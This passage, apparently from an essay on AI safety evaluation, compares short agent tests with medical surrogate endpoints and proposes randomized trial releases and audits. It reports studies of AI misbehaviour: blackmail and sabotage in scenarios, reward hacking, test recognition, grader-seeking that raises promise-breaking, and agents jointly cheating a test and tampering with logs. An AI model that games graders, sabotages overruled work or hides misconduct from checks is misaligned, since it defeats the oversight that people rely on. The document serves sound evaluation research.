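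The result is also about the share of e-mails that are misaligned, not the number per day. If agents wrote more e-mails later in the year, the number of misaligned e-mails per agent per day could have stayed the same or risen while the share fell. The result also doesn't cover what agents did besides writing e-mails.

The study doesn't compare safeguards or training methods, so it can't be used to test the Prentice criterion or trial-level association. Its data could be used to check whether the models that behaved worst in the first month also behaved worst later, but the answer would be imprecise because each agent sent about 33 e-mails on average, or fewer than three a month over a full year.

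The study identifies conditions that a short test might omit. The odds of a misaligned e-mail were 1.65 times as high if the other agent had recently sent one, and 1.58 times as high if the sender was low on stock, although the second result was weaker when other models classified the e-mails. A one-hour test with new partners contains no history of bad treatment, and while a developer could write one into the scenario, they would first have to know that it matters.

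The model that does better early in a test can do worse later, at least in business performance. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-BENCH*, had agents run a simulated software company for 500 days. Claude Opus 4.8 at first won more customers than Claude Fable 5 but lost all of them partway through, while Fable 5 kept a smaller number throughout. However, the final score was the cash left at the end, and both models' best runs finished with more cash than they started with. Each model had three runs, too few to estimate how often such reversals happen.

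### Training that improves one test and not another

A developer who uses a short test as a surrogate has to know what an improved score means after training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of training on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the results with scenarios in which an agent can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before the new training, the model took such actions in 22 percent of runs.

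The researchers trace these failures to the earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. That training was enough for models that people used mainly for chat, but not for agents. Chat tests alone would not have revealed the problem.

They first trained the model on thousands of scenarios built like the test, using examples in which the agent behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15 percent. Examples that also gave good reasons for the behaviour lowered it to about 3 percent, and adding more of these lowered it to about 1 percent. They then tried training on chats unlike the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. This achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text.

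On a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, the model trained on advice did better than the models trained on test-like scenarios. Models with about the same score on one test therefore behaved differently depending on their training, which the Prentice criterion rules out. This result closely resembles the invented comparison of trainings A and B, in which B used exercises similar to the test.

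Anthropic saw the same problem in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Training on chats can still improve agents, since the advice that helped consisted entirely of chats. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises also helped, even though the exercises didn't require them. The improvement depended on the content and variety of the training. The study is limited as evidence on surrogates because the broader assessment is also a short test, and nobody observed these models over months of work.

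*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an intervention that passed its early tests and then made matters worse. The paper studies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that models that learn to do this can become misaligned in general. They mostly prevented this wider misalignment by telling the model during training that such exploits were acceptable, apparently because the model then did not learn to associate them with bad behaviour.

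Jose and Stastny tried to give a model this belief in advance. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The method worked on the early tests, in which the model expressed the belief when asked, applied it to related tasks, and defended it when challenged.

They then trained the model on coding tasks with flawed scoring until it exploited the flaws almost every time. On a scale where higher means more misaligned, it scored from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for models not given the documents. Stating the same idea in the prompt during the coding tasks did prevent the misalignment.

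This is close to the surrogate paradox, since the intervention improved the early measure and worsened the later outcome. It is not a full example, because nobody had shown that models with the belief usually turn out better. The researchers had inferred this from the prompt's success. There was also a warning sign before the coding tasks, when the model behaved worse in a scenario where it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. The later outcome was measured after further training, not after months of operation, so the example shows that such a reversal is possible in AI models but not how common it is in use.

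A good score can also fail to carry over to scenarios that developers have not thought of. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the older blackmail tests, but they also found new failures. In one scenario, an agent at an AI laboratory objects to an experiment and its manager overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so secretly, but it interfered openly without permission in 13 of 20 runs. These rates do not predict how often the models would do this at work, because the researchers deliberately searched for scenarios that cause trouble.

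The scenario also suggests that researchers could test long-run behaviour quickly by supplying the agent with a long history. The agent's instructions state that it has worked on the project for two months, and it finds the record of the dispute in old messages. To validate this method, researchers would have to compare such agents with others that had really done two months of work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

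In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, about 1,200 agents in separate closed environments used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they developed a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with its logs.

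The misconduct took days and many agents to develop. A one-hour test of a single agent would have ended before the cheat was complete and could not have included the cooperation that followed.

But the incident can help us judge how well tests predict behaviour only if we can compare it with earlier tests of the same models for the same kind of conduct. The break-in would count in favour of those tests if they had found a strong tendency to cheat, and against them if they had found none. Even then, it would be a single case without a comparison group, so it could show that a test had missed a danger, but not whether changes in the test score predict changes in what agents do.

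## Where does the comparison with medicine break down?

Researchers have little direct evidence on whether short tests predict how agents behave over months, so much of the case for caution rests on medicine's record with surrogates. But some differences between AI models and patients make short tests less trustworthy than medical surrogates, while others make the tests easier to validate.

### Models can recognise tests

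Unlike a heart being monitored to see whether a drug suppresses extra beats, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Psychologists have a similar problem when they test people. *Understanding and Assessing Cultural Intelligence* gives three criteria for a test of maximum rather than typical performance: people know they are being evaluated, they accept that they should try their hardest, and the test is short enough for them to stay focused. A one-hour task may meet all three if the model recognises it as a test, whereas three months of routine work meets none.

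Test recognition makes results most misleading when an intervention changes how often it happens. Suppose a model commits 10 acts of misconduct per 1,000 tasks that it takes for real work, and none when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, evaluators will count 5 acts per 1,000 test tasks. If further training raises recognition to 80 percent and changes nothing else, the count falls to 2, although the model behaves no better in real work. If recognition stayed at 50 percent, a safeguard that halved real misconduct would also halve the count.

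Developers can make tests harder to recognise, as OpenAI did for single chat replies by replaying real conversations.

### Training turns the test into a target

Drug companies also select compounds for their effect on a surrogate. But they choose from a limited number, while training repeatedly adjusts a model in whatever direction raises its score.

Selection alone can make a model look better behaved than it is. Suppose ten versions of a model each average 10 acts of misconduct per 1,000 tasks. If the developer tests each version on 1,000 tasks and keeps the one with the lowest count, that count will typically be 5 or 6 by luck alone. Retesting that version on new tasks would correct this error, but it might not reveal that the model had learned to please whoever grades it.

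Technology firms call a related problem metric gaming. *Evaluating for the long term* gives an example in which past experiments show that engagement after 7 days correlates with engagement after 60 days. A team then sends users a notification every seventh day. This raises 7-day engagement in a way that the past experiments did not, so the correlation may no longer hold.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied how training changes a model's response to its grader, the automated process that scores its output. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what the developers want behaves identically to one that does what the grader rewards. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that what the grader rewarded conflicted with what the developers wanted.

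Researchers used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They trained pairs of copies of each version on thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In each pair, one copy's documents said that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. The difference between the copies showed whose preference the model followed. Stating the preferences in the prompt was less reliable because models could take it for a test. GPT-5.5, for example, took it for a test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred.

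Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models followed the grader more as training proceeded, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the results changed little over training, so it is unlikely that later versions simply absorbed the documents better.

The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

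| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Promise-breaking rose from 40 to 87 percent over training where the model believed that finishing the task earned the reward. A developer whose test plainly rewarded honesty would instead see it fall from 24 to 9 percent, and might conclude that training had made the model more honest. The individual percentages should be treated with caution because both sets of documents made the early version more honest than it had been before, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. The gap between the copies, which widened from 16 to 78 points, is firmer evidence. A similar pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports.

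Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by altering the files that checked their work. The average shift towards the grader's preferred way of writing lists rose from 33 to 86 points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in another.

The evidence on o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short, simple tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was smaller and less certain. The study shows that training can make good behaviour depend on the model's prediction of what a grader will reward, but it doesn't show how such a model behaves over months.

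Developers can keep some tests out of training. This guards against a model practising a particular test format, which was the weakness of training Claude on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. It is less effective against a model that has learned to work out what any grader wants, since that model can do the same on an unfamiliar test. More varied training may not solve this, because greater variety makes reward-seeking more likely in the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*.

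### New generations and identical copies

Blood-pressure drugs act on much the same human biology today as in the stroke trial of 1991, but a new AI model may differ from its predecessor in training, abilities and skill at recognising tests. Schultzberg assumes that past changes and the next one come from the same population. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the paper, and a new generation of models could easily violate it.

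Medicine is less stable than this contrast suggests, because a new drug can act in a new way, as fluoride did. AI developers can also repeat a validation much faster than the twelve years SABRE needed. But the four OpenAI models in the replay study appeared within about seven months, so by the time a three-month study had been prepared, run and analysed, the next model might already be in use.

Copies of one model also share its faults. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious misconduct in a month. If they fail independently, an average of one agent fails each month, and more than five fail in fewer than 1 month in 1,000. If they all respond to the same rare event, the average is still one failure a month, but in almost every month no agent fails, and in the rare exceptions all 10,000 do. A developer who knows only how a safeguard changes the average rate cannot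 tell which of these cases applies. Schultzberg notes that language models used as graders can favour their own output, which may add to the problem.

One advantage of shared faults is that a developer who finds a fault in one copy of an AI system has found it in every copy, and can correct all the copies together.

### Harm that may happen only once

When the CAST investigators stopped encainide and flecainide, they ended the patients' exposure to the drugs. Stopping a trial of AI agents might not end the harm if an agent had already copied itself to computers outside the developer's control. It would also be impossible to validate a short test as a surrogate for a disaster that can happen only once, because there would be no pairs of treatment effects to compare.

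Researchers can let agents cause disasters in a simulation, or count earlier steps such as attempts to gain unauthorised access. These measures are useful, but someone would still have to show that they predict real disasters. Methods from medicine don't solve this problem, because they rely on outcomes that are common enough to count, such as strokes, fractures and deaths from disease.

### What developers can observe and doctors must infer

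Doctors cannot observe how a treated patient would have fared without treatment, but *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* describes one way to estimate it. Doctors record a patient's heart before and after treatment, and a model trained on untreated patients predicts the risk of heart failure from each recording. If the recordings are two years apart, the model forecasts seven years ahead from the first and five years ahead from the second, so both predict risk at the same date. The forecast from the first recording serves as the estimate of the patient's risk without treatment. The method relies on six assumptions, several of which researchers cannot test.

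A developer can save an agent's memory and files, then run it from the same point with and without a safeguard. Chance affects each run, so one pair proves little, but the developer can repeat both runs hundreds of times. Principal surrogacy requires the surrogate's value both with and without the treatment, and these runs supply both, whereas a medical trial cannot observe them together. The runs can also show whether the safeguard changes short-run behaviour in the same situations in which it changes long-run behaviour. In VanderWeele's account, critics of a surrogate would otherwise have to settle that question by judgement.

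Matching runs by starting point also reduces the number of runs needed. If the outcomes have variance σ² and two runs from the same starting point have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), compared with 2σ² for unrelated runs. With a correlation of 0.8, a developer needs a fifth as many pairs for the same precision. This benefit may shrink in long runs, because small early differences can lead the agents into different situations.

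Copies of an AI model are easy to make. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each of the four versions of o3 in their study of coding style, 144 in all, while SABRE spent years gathering 52 trials. But even a large number of short runs does not measure the long-run outcome. According to *Evaluating for the long term*, online platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, yet many have too few long experiments to learn a surrogate. The long experiments are also unrepresentative, because teams usually stop ordinary experiments early when the effect is very large, whether good or bad.

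A simulated year can pass quickly but may contain little experience. In the vending-machine study, an average agent sent no more e-mails in a simulated year than many office workers send in a day or two. If an agent's behaviour drifts because of what it stores in memory, the number of actions it has taken and the amount it has stored matter more than how much simulated time has passed.

Researchers can also inspect a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which a monitor of this activity detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed. Such experiments can test whether an internal signal affects behaviour or merely accompanies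 it. But an internal signal is itself a surrogate for long-run behaviour, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that researchers do not yet understand these signals well enough for rigorous safety assessment.

### Is a short task a sample of the behaviour itself?

The most serious objection to the comparison with medicine is that short tasks can measure misconduct directly, whereas cholesterol is only a predictor of heart attacks. On this view, using short tasks to predict long-run behaviour is like using deaths in the first month after treatment to predict deaths over five years.

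Psychologists make a similar distinction between signs and samples. An intelligence test is a sign of how well someone may do a job, while an hour of doing the job is a sample. *Predicting Performance in Higher Education Using Proximal Predictors* reports that samples have predicted behaviour better than signs, and that a large review found work samples to be the best predictors of job performance. *Admission testing for higher education* traces the use of samples to the idea that current performance on representative tasks predicts later performance. This evidence supports using short tasks to choose among models, but it does not show that coaching applicants for the work sample makes them better employees, which is closer to the evidence needed for a surrogate.

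A treatment's early effect on deaths can be a good guide to its long-run effect. In a trial of 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients within 35 days. After ten years there were still 23 fewer deaths per 1,000, although that figure is less precise.

Early results can also be misleading about which treatment is better. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that may burst. Surgeons can repair one in the abdomen through a large incision, called open surgery, or by threading a graft into place through an artery. *A primer on infrarenal abdominal aortic aneurysms* reports that in a British trial, 1.8 percent of patients died within 30 days of the graft procedure, compared with 4.3 percent after open surgery.

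Patel, Sweeting and colleagues (2016), in *Endovascular versus open repair of abdominal aortic aneurysm in 15-years' follow-up*, followed the trial's 1,252 patients for an average of 12.7 years. More than eight years after the start, the death rate was 25 percent higher in the endovascular group (confidence interval 0 to 56 percent). The repaired aneurysm burst and killed 13 patients in the endovascular group and two in the open-surgery group. Over the whole period, total deaths did not clearly differ between the groups. Early deaths mostly measured the danger of the operation and could not show how well the repair would last.

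For agents, the sample argument works if conduct stays roughly constant over time and across situations. It can also work when the rate of misconduct changes, if the safeguard lowers that rate by the same percentage at every stage. A one-hour task would then give the correct percentage reduction, but not the correct total amount of misconduct.

The argument fails when misconduct depends on something that builds up. Suppose agents work for a month, or 720 hours, and commit careless misconduct at a steady rate of 1 act per 1,000 hours. After 200 hours people trust them with wider access, which makes serious misconduct possible at 4 acts per 1,000 hours. An average agent commits 0.72 careless and 2.08 serious acts, or 2.80 in total. A safeguard that halves only the careless acts lowers misconduct by 50 percent in one-hour tasks and by 13 percent over the month. If people also trust the better-behaved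 agents sooner, and grant the access after 50 hours, the total rises to 3.04. The short task then shows a large improvement while misconduct over the month increases by 9 percent. (These figures are invented.)

The first hour of a new run is also a poor sample of a long run, because some situations arise only later. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young treat the step from tested situations to other situations as a separate assumption from the step from a bare model to an agent with tools. Hours drawn at random from month-long runs would include those later situations, but this would require doing the long runs first.

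Technology firms have the most experience with short samples of long-run outcomes, and their experience is fairly encouraging. *Evaluating for the long term* reports agreement among its experts that early and late effects usually have the same sign, and cites Microsoft researchers who could not find an experiment in which a clear effect later became a clear effect in the opposite direction. The exceptions often involve the quality of what users see. When Facebook switched off some of its quality rules for a random group, including those against clickbait, activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people searched more at first, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

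This pattern fits the invented example, because users' trust grows or erodes over time. It also suggests that reversals may be uncommon when nothing like trust accumulates. But the experts admit that there is little systematic public evidence.

### Do medicine's failures make short tests hopeless?

Some medical surrogates are reliable. Blood pressure and hip bone density both passed demanding checks, and the famous failures are a selection of striking cases, so they overstate how often surrogates mislead. The experts from technology firms think that published work overstates reversals in their field for the same reason. The failures in medicine therefore don't show that short tests of AI are hopeless, even though AI models change rapidly and doctors had the advantages of stable human biology and decades of research.

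Those successes depended on paired data from trials and on a narrow context of use. Developers could meet both conditions for AI agents, and could create many of the comparisons themselves. They would be unlikely to succeed if models consistently hid misconduct during short tests, or if the relation between short tasks and long-run behaviour changed with every generation. Developers could use long runs to check for both problems.

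Even a successful surrogate captures only some of a treatment's effects. Bisphosphonates, a common class of osteoporosis drugs, raise bone density but also increase the risk of an unusual type of fracture (*Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*). A short test could likewise predict a safeguard's effect on deception correctly but miss a new kind of harm.

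Some conclusions hold whether one treats a short task as a marker or as a sample. Long runs are still necessary, because even the sample argument depends on how conduct changes over time. An improved score is weaker evidence if the developer trained the model on similar tasks or if the model has learned to please graders. Short tasks are more credible as tests of frequent misconduct that an agent could commit at any moment than of misconduct that requires months of accumulated access. Neither argument provides a way to validate a test for a disaster that can happen only once.

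## How can a proxy be used before it is validated?

It took twelve years to validate hip bone density as a surrogate, and few AI developers would wait that long to release an agent. Under US drug law, the FDA may approve a drug based on its effect on a surrogate that nobody has validated yet. It normally requires the maker to run a confirmatory trial afterwards to test whether patients benefit. The FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 of these accelerated approvals up to 30 June 2025. AI developers could adopt a similar arrangement, and should learn from its failures.

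### From the HIV epidemic to a general rule

In the late 1980s, the only approved drug for people with AIDS was AZT, which some could not tolerate and many no longer benefited from. Kessler (1994), then head of the FDA, recalled in *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture* that activists had climbed the walls of the agency's building to demand unproven drugs. In April 1991, the maker of a second drug, ddI, applied for approval based on early studies of 170 adults and 98 children, with no control group. A controlled trial was under way, but clear results were up to a year away. FDA staff looked at the trial's data early and saw that ddI slightly raised patients' CD4 cell counts, a measure of immune strength.

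The FDA approved ddI in October 1991 mainly for this reason, and warned that it would withdraw the drug if the expected benefit did not appear. In April 1992 the drug's maker presented persuasive evidence of a benefit. The new data also allowed the FDA to recommend a lower, safer dose.

The agency made this a general rule on 11 December 1992, according to the FDA's *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval*. The current law, the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, requires that the drug treat a serious or life-threatening condition and that its effect on the surrogate be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The evidence may come from epidemiology or from knowledge of the disease or the drug, so the law doesn't require a collection of trials that measured both outcomes. The FDA also considers how severe and rare the disease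 is and whether other treatments exist.

If the FDA requires a confirmatory trial, it must set the trial's conditions, such as a completion date, by the day it approves the drug. It may withdraw the drug if the maker doesn't pursue the trial diligently, if the trial doesn't confirm the benefit, if other evidence casts doubt on the drug's safety or effectiveness, or if the maker advertises the drug misleadingly. The FDA can therefore withdraw a drug without proving that it is harmful.

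The pathway's best example of a surrogate that was later validated also comes from HIV treatment. By 1994 Kessler considered CD4 counts a weaker guide to patients' health than the FDA had hoped. Researchers turned to viral load, the amount of the virus's genetic material in the blood. In July 1997 an FDA advisory panel agreed that lasting suppression of the virus predicts a benefit to patients. The journalist Seachrist reported that the panel's chair found the data extraordinarily strong but still insisted on further studies after approval. The FDA's *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements* then explained how drug makers could use viral load for regular as well as accelerated approval. The FDA eventually stopped using accelerated approval for HIV drugs, which RPM Report's *A Milestone for Accelerated Approval* treats as good news.

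Patients with other diseases have also received drugs years earlier. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, credit the pathway with early access to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of a form of leukaemia. The maker of pembrolizumab, a cancer drug, says the drug reached patients about three years sooner than it otherwise would have.

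### Aducanumab and bevacizumab

Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, clears deposits of the protein amyloid from the brain. The FDA's advisers voted against regular approval because they found the evidence of clinical benefit inadequate. In June 2021 the agency gave the drug accelerated approval instead, based on its effect on amyloid, and three of the advisers resigned. The maker initially charged $56,000 a year.

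The critics had a good argument, because a surrogate is useful when nobody has measured the true outcome yet, and here investigators had measured it. The FDA relied on the surrogate after its advisers had found the direct evidence disappointing. An AI developer would make the same mistake by citing good results on short tasks after a long run had gone badly.

In a harder case, the FDA gave bevacizumab accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth. Four confirmatory trials then failed to show a benefit, and the agency announced in late 2010 that it would withdraw the approval. The maker appealed, and the withdrawal took effect in late 2011. Kaltenboeck and colleagues link the lack of a survival benefit to deaths caused by the treatment.

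Many interviewees nevertheless cited bevacizumab as an example of the pathway working as intended, since the trials took place and the FDA acted on the results. That is a fair description of the procedure, but patients had taken the drug for about three years. Whether that was acceptable depends on how often other drugs approved through the pathway turn out to help.

### What happened after approval

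In the 1992 rule, the FDA predicted that its procedures would not bring large numbers of ineffective drugs to market. Ian Liu, Edward Cliff and colleagues at Harvard Medical School checked what happened to 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017 with more than five years of follow-up, counting each use of a drug (indication) separately. According to the American Association for Cancer Research's press release *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), 43 percent showed a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. The FDA converted 63 percent to regular approval, 22 percent left the market, and trials of the other 15 percent were still running.

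Twenty indications had a clinical benefit and 29 were converted, so the FDA converted at least nine without such evidence. The drugs may still work for those nine, because patients in a control group often receive the new drug once their cancer progresses, which can hide a real gain in survival. But the benefit remains unconfirmed if the confirmatory trial can't detect it.

The benefit also varies widely between drugs. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) studied 90 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. It estimated that about 179,000 people insured by Medicare, the US programme for older people, received these drugs during early access and gained 76,000 years of life, or about five months each. But three approvals accounted for 68 percent of the gain. The drugs added no years of life in 41 of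 the 90 indications and shortened life in four.

The extra cost to Medicare was about $263,000 per year of life gained, compared with the $100,000 to $150,000 that US analysts commonly consider good value for a year in good health. These are model estimates, which usually count no gain where survival data are missing. On these figures, the pathway relies on a few very successful drugs to make up for many disappointing ones. Patients who receive a disappointing drug still experience its side effects.

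Many of the trials meant to confirm a benefit also used a surrogate.

| Study | Conversions to regular approval | Based on surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Cliff and colleagues, cancer, 2013–2023 | 48 | 28 |
| Naci and colleagues, cancer, 2012–2020 | 51 | 26 |
| Liu and colleagues, other diseases, 2013–2024 | 19 | 10 |

The two cancer studies overlap. Craven (2025), in *Study*, reports the figures for other diseases, and adds that the confirming trial used the same endpoint as the first trial for seven of the 19 products. Repeating a measurement can show that the first result was not a fluke, but it can't show that the surrogate predicts anything. After conversion, the maker is also under less pressure to find out whether it does, because the FDA has much less power to demand further trials.

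Most cancer drugs are approved without a requirement to confirm their benefit later. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reports a count of 385 approvals from 2006 to 2025. A little over a quarter were accelerated, and most were regular approvals based on surrogates. The share based on tumour response rose from 10 percent in the first five years to 43 percent in the last five, while the share based on overall survival fell from 40 to 19 percent.

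Drug makers that are required to run confirmatory trials often finish them late. Federal inspectors found in 2022 that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion date. One reason is that patients who can get a drug from their doctor have little incentive to join a trial in which they might not receive it. In late 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to require that confirmatory trials be under way before approval. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* linked an early start to faster completion, which supports this change, though makers who start early may also be better organised.

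### A trial release for AI agents

Take again the safeguard that cuts misconduct on one-hour tasks from 12 to 4 per 1,000, now built into a new version of an agent. Nobody has validated the tasks, but the laboratory has reason to think that the agent will also behave better over months. An arrangement modelled on accelerated approval would let it release the new version on a small scale while it finds out. (The figures here are invented.)

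The laboratory limits the release to three months and 800 agents, and gives them no access to payments or other sensitive systems. It randomly assigns half of the agents to the new version and half to the old one. Before the release, it publishes a forecast that the new version will reduce misconduct from 6 to 2 per 1,000 agent-days. It also commits to going back to the old version unless the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction excludes zero. Reviewers then count misconduct in both groups without knowing which version each agent uses.

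Each group supplies 36,000 agent-days. If days within the same run have a correlation of 0.1, these carry about as much information as 3,600 independent days. If the forecast is correct, the measured reduction should be about 4 per 1,000, with a margin of error of 2.9. The new version would then have a 77 percent chance of passing. With 580 agents in each group, the chance would be 90 percent.

The withdrawal rule matters as much as the number of agents. A safeguard with no effect would pass this test only about 2.5 percent of the time. If the laboratory instead promised to withdraw the new version only when it was clearly worse than the old one, the same safeguard would stay in use about 97.5 percent of the time. Drug law, at least as written, takes the stricter approach, because a trial that fails to confirm the benefit is enough to justify withdrawal.

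The comparison should begin before a general release, because customers who can already get the new version will be reluctant to accept the old one. The result applies only to the conditions of the trial. If the agents had no access to payments during the trial, the laboratory would have to repeat the comparison before granting that access. Drug regulators are less strict about this. According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, the FDA changed the indication in 62 percent of conversions from accelerated to regular approval, often to cover patients at an earlier stage of treatment or a broader group.

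Early release also needs a justification. Accelerated approval is for serious diseases, where patients can die while they wait. The case for releasing a safeguard early is comparable if the agents it applies to are already in use, because misconduct continues while the laboratory waits. The case is weaker for a new model whose main advantage is that it does more work, because the harm from a three-month delay is then mostly commercial.

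### Why developers should keep checking releases that look safe

A laboratory whose trial releases go well may start to rely on the short tasks alone. Schultzberg points out that it then stops collecting the evidence that justified relying on them. For example, if a company releases changes with large gains on the test, rejects those with large losses and runs live experiments on the rest, it measures the effect on users only for changes with middling scores.

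Those experiments can look normal even when the releases are harmful. Schultzberg proves that the results for the middling changes are compatible with any share of harmful releases, from none to all. If developers have found ways to raise a test score without improving the product, the changes with large gains on the test are also the most likely to cause problems.

The remedy is to run a live experiment anyway on some releases chosen at random. If staff chose the releases, the results would not represent the others. These audits need not delay a release, because the company can give the change to most users and withhold it from a small comparison group.

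Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period, improvements on the test beyond 2 points make the outcome for users worse. Without audits, the company then releases about 19 changes per period, of which 31 percent are useless or harmful. The rule was supposed to keep that share below 10 percent.

| | No audits | 40% of releases audited |
|---|---|---|
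| Chance of detecting the problem | 1.7% | 96% |
| Useless or harmful releases after the problem begins | 59 | 23 |

With audits, detection typically took 3.5 periods, or roughly 27 audited releases. An AI laboratory has far fewer releases to audit. If it made ten changes to its agents each quarter and audited four of them, 27 audits would take nearly seven quarters, and each result would arrive three months after the release. Such a laboratory should audit every important release. The short tasks would still save time, because the laboratory could use them to begin a release while the long measurement runs.

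Regular drug approvals based on surrogates have the same problem. If nobody has to measure survival after approval, a surrogate can stop predicting it without anyone noticing.

### Harm that a trial release would miss or could not undo

A confirmatory phase protects people only if someone can detect the harm and stop it in time. The 400 agents on the new version provide 1,200 agent-months of observation. If none of them commits serious misconduct, the laboratory can rule out a rate above roughly 1 in 330 per month, after allowing for correlation between months. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would probably go unnoticed, but could mean several incidents a day once a million agents were running.

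Investigators can also miss harm because they measure the wrong thing. Manyara and colleagues describe BELLINI, a trial of the drug venetoclax in a blood cancer. The drug delayed disease progression, the main outcome, but more patients died. The investigators noticed because they had also recorded survival, and they stopped the trial early. Reviewers of a trial release should likewise look for misconduct that the safeguard was not meant to prevent.

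An agent that knows it is on probation could behave well only until the probation ends. Random audits after general release make this strategy harder, because the agent can't count on a date when the checks will stop. The audits help less if the agent can recognise them.

Withdrawal can also be slow. Drug makers have contested three withdrawals of accelerated approvals, which took 11, 30 and 7 months, the last under the faster procedure of 2022. Patients may object too. After several patients died, the FDA demanded a halt to shipments of Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle disease. Families protested, and the agency let treatment resume for patients who could still walk. Businesses that depend on an agent would probably resist its withdrawal, so the laboratory should publish the conditions for withdrawal before it knows whom they will hurt.

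A laboratory can switch off an agent within minutes if it runs the agent on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). Code the agent wrote and any copies it made of itself may also stay in use after the agent is switched off. Where switching off the agent would not stop the harm, the safeguards have to work before the trial release begins.

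### What laboratories do now

OpenAI's replay study has two parts of this arrangement, a registered forecast and a later measurement of real use, though only for single replies. The researchers compared the model's rates with its predecessor's earlier rates, so changes in what users asked could have affected the result. A wrong forecast was treated only as evidence against the method and did not commit OpenAI to withdrawing the model.

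Outside investigations, such as the one into the break-in at Hugging Face, can uncover misconduct that no test was designed to detect. But they begin with a known failure, so they don't show how often a safeguard fails. A trial release would add a comparison group and a withdrawal criterion set in advance.

### An honest report of short tests

Medical researchers have agreed on what a trial report should contain if the main outcome is a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues drew up the list, CONSORT-Surrogate, after surveying almost 200 people from 30 countries, including investigators, regulators and patients. The table shows its eleven items, two of them combined, with examples of how a laboratory might apply the items to the safeguard above.

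| What investigators should report | Example for the safeguard |
|---|---|
| That the main outcome is a surrogate, and what it replaces (in the abstract and the introduction) | Misconduct on one-hour tasks replaces misconduct over three months |
| Why they used a surrogate | A three-month study would have delayed the safeguard |
| Evidence that it is valid for this use, or the lack of it | No study has compared the two effects for this type of training |
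| Whether the sample size was based on an effect large enough to predict a benefit | No; the surrogate threshold effect is unknown |
| Results for each part of a combined outcome | Separate counts of broken rules, false reports and attempts to gain access |
| What the result implies for the true outcome, and the balance of benefit and risk | A long-run benefit is plausible but unconfirmed |
| Whether the study was large and long enough to reveal harm | It could not reveal misconduct that takes weeks to develop |
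| Plans to confirm the result | A three-month comparison, with its completion date and withdrawal rule |
| Whether participants knew about the surrogate | Customers learned of it before they agreed to take part |
| How others can get the data, if both outcomes were measured | Other researchers can request the paired results |

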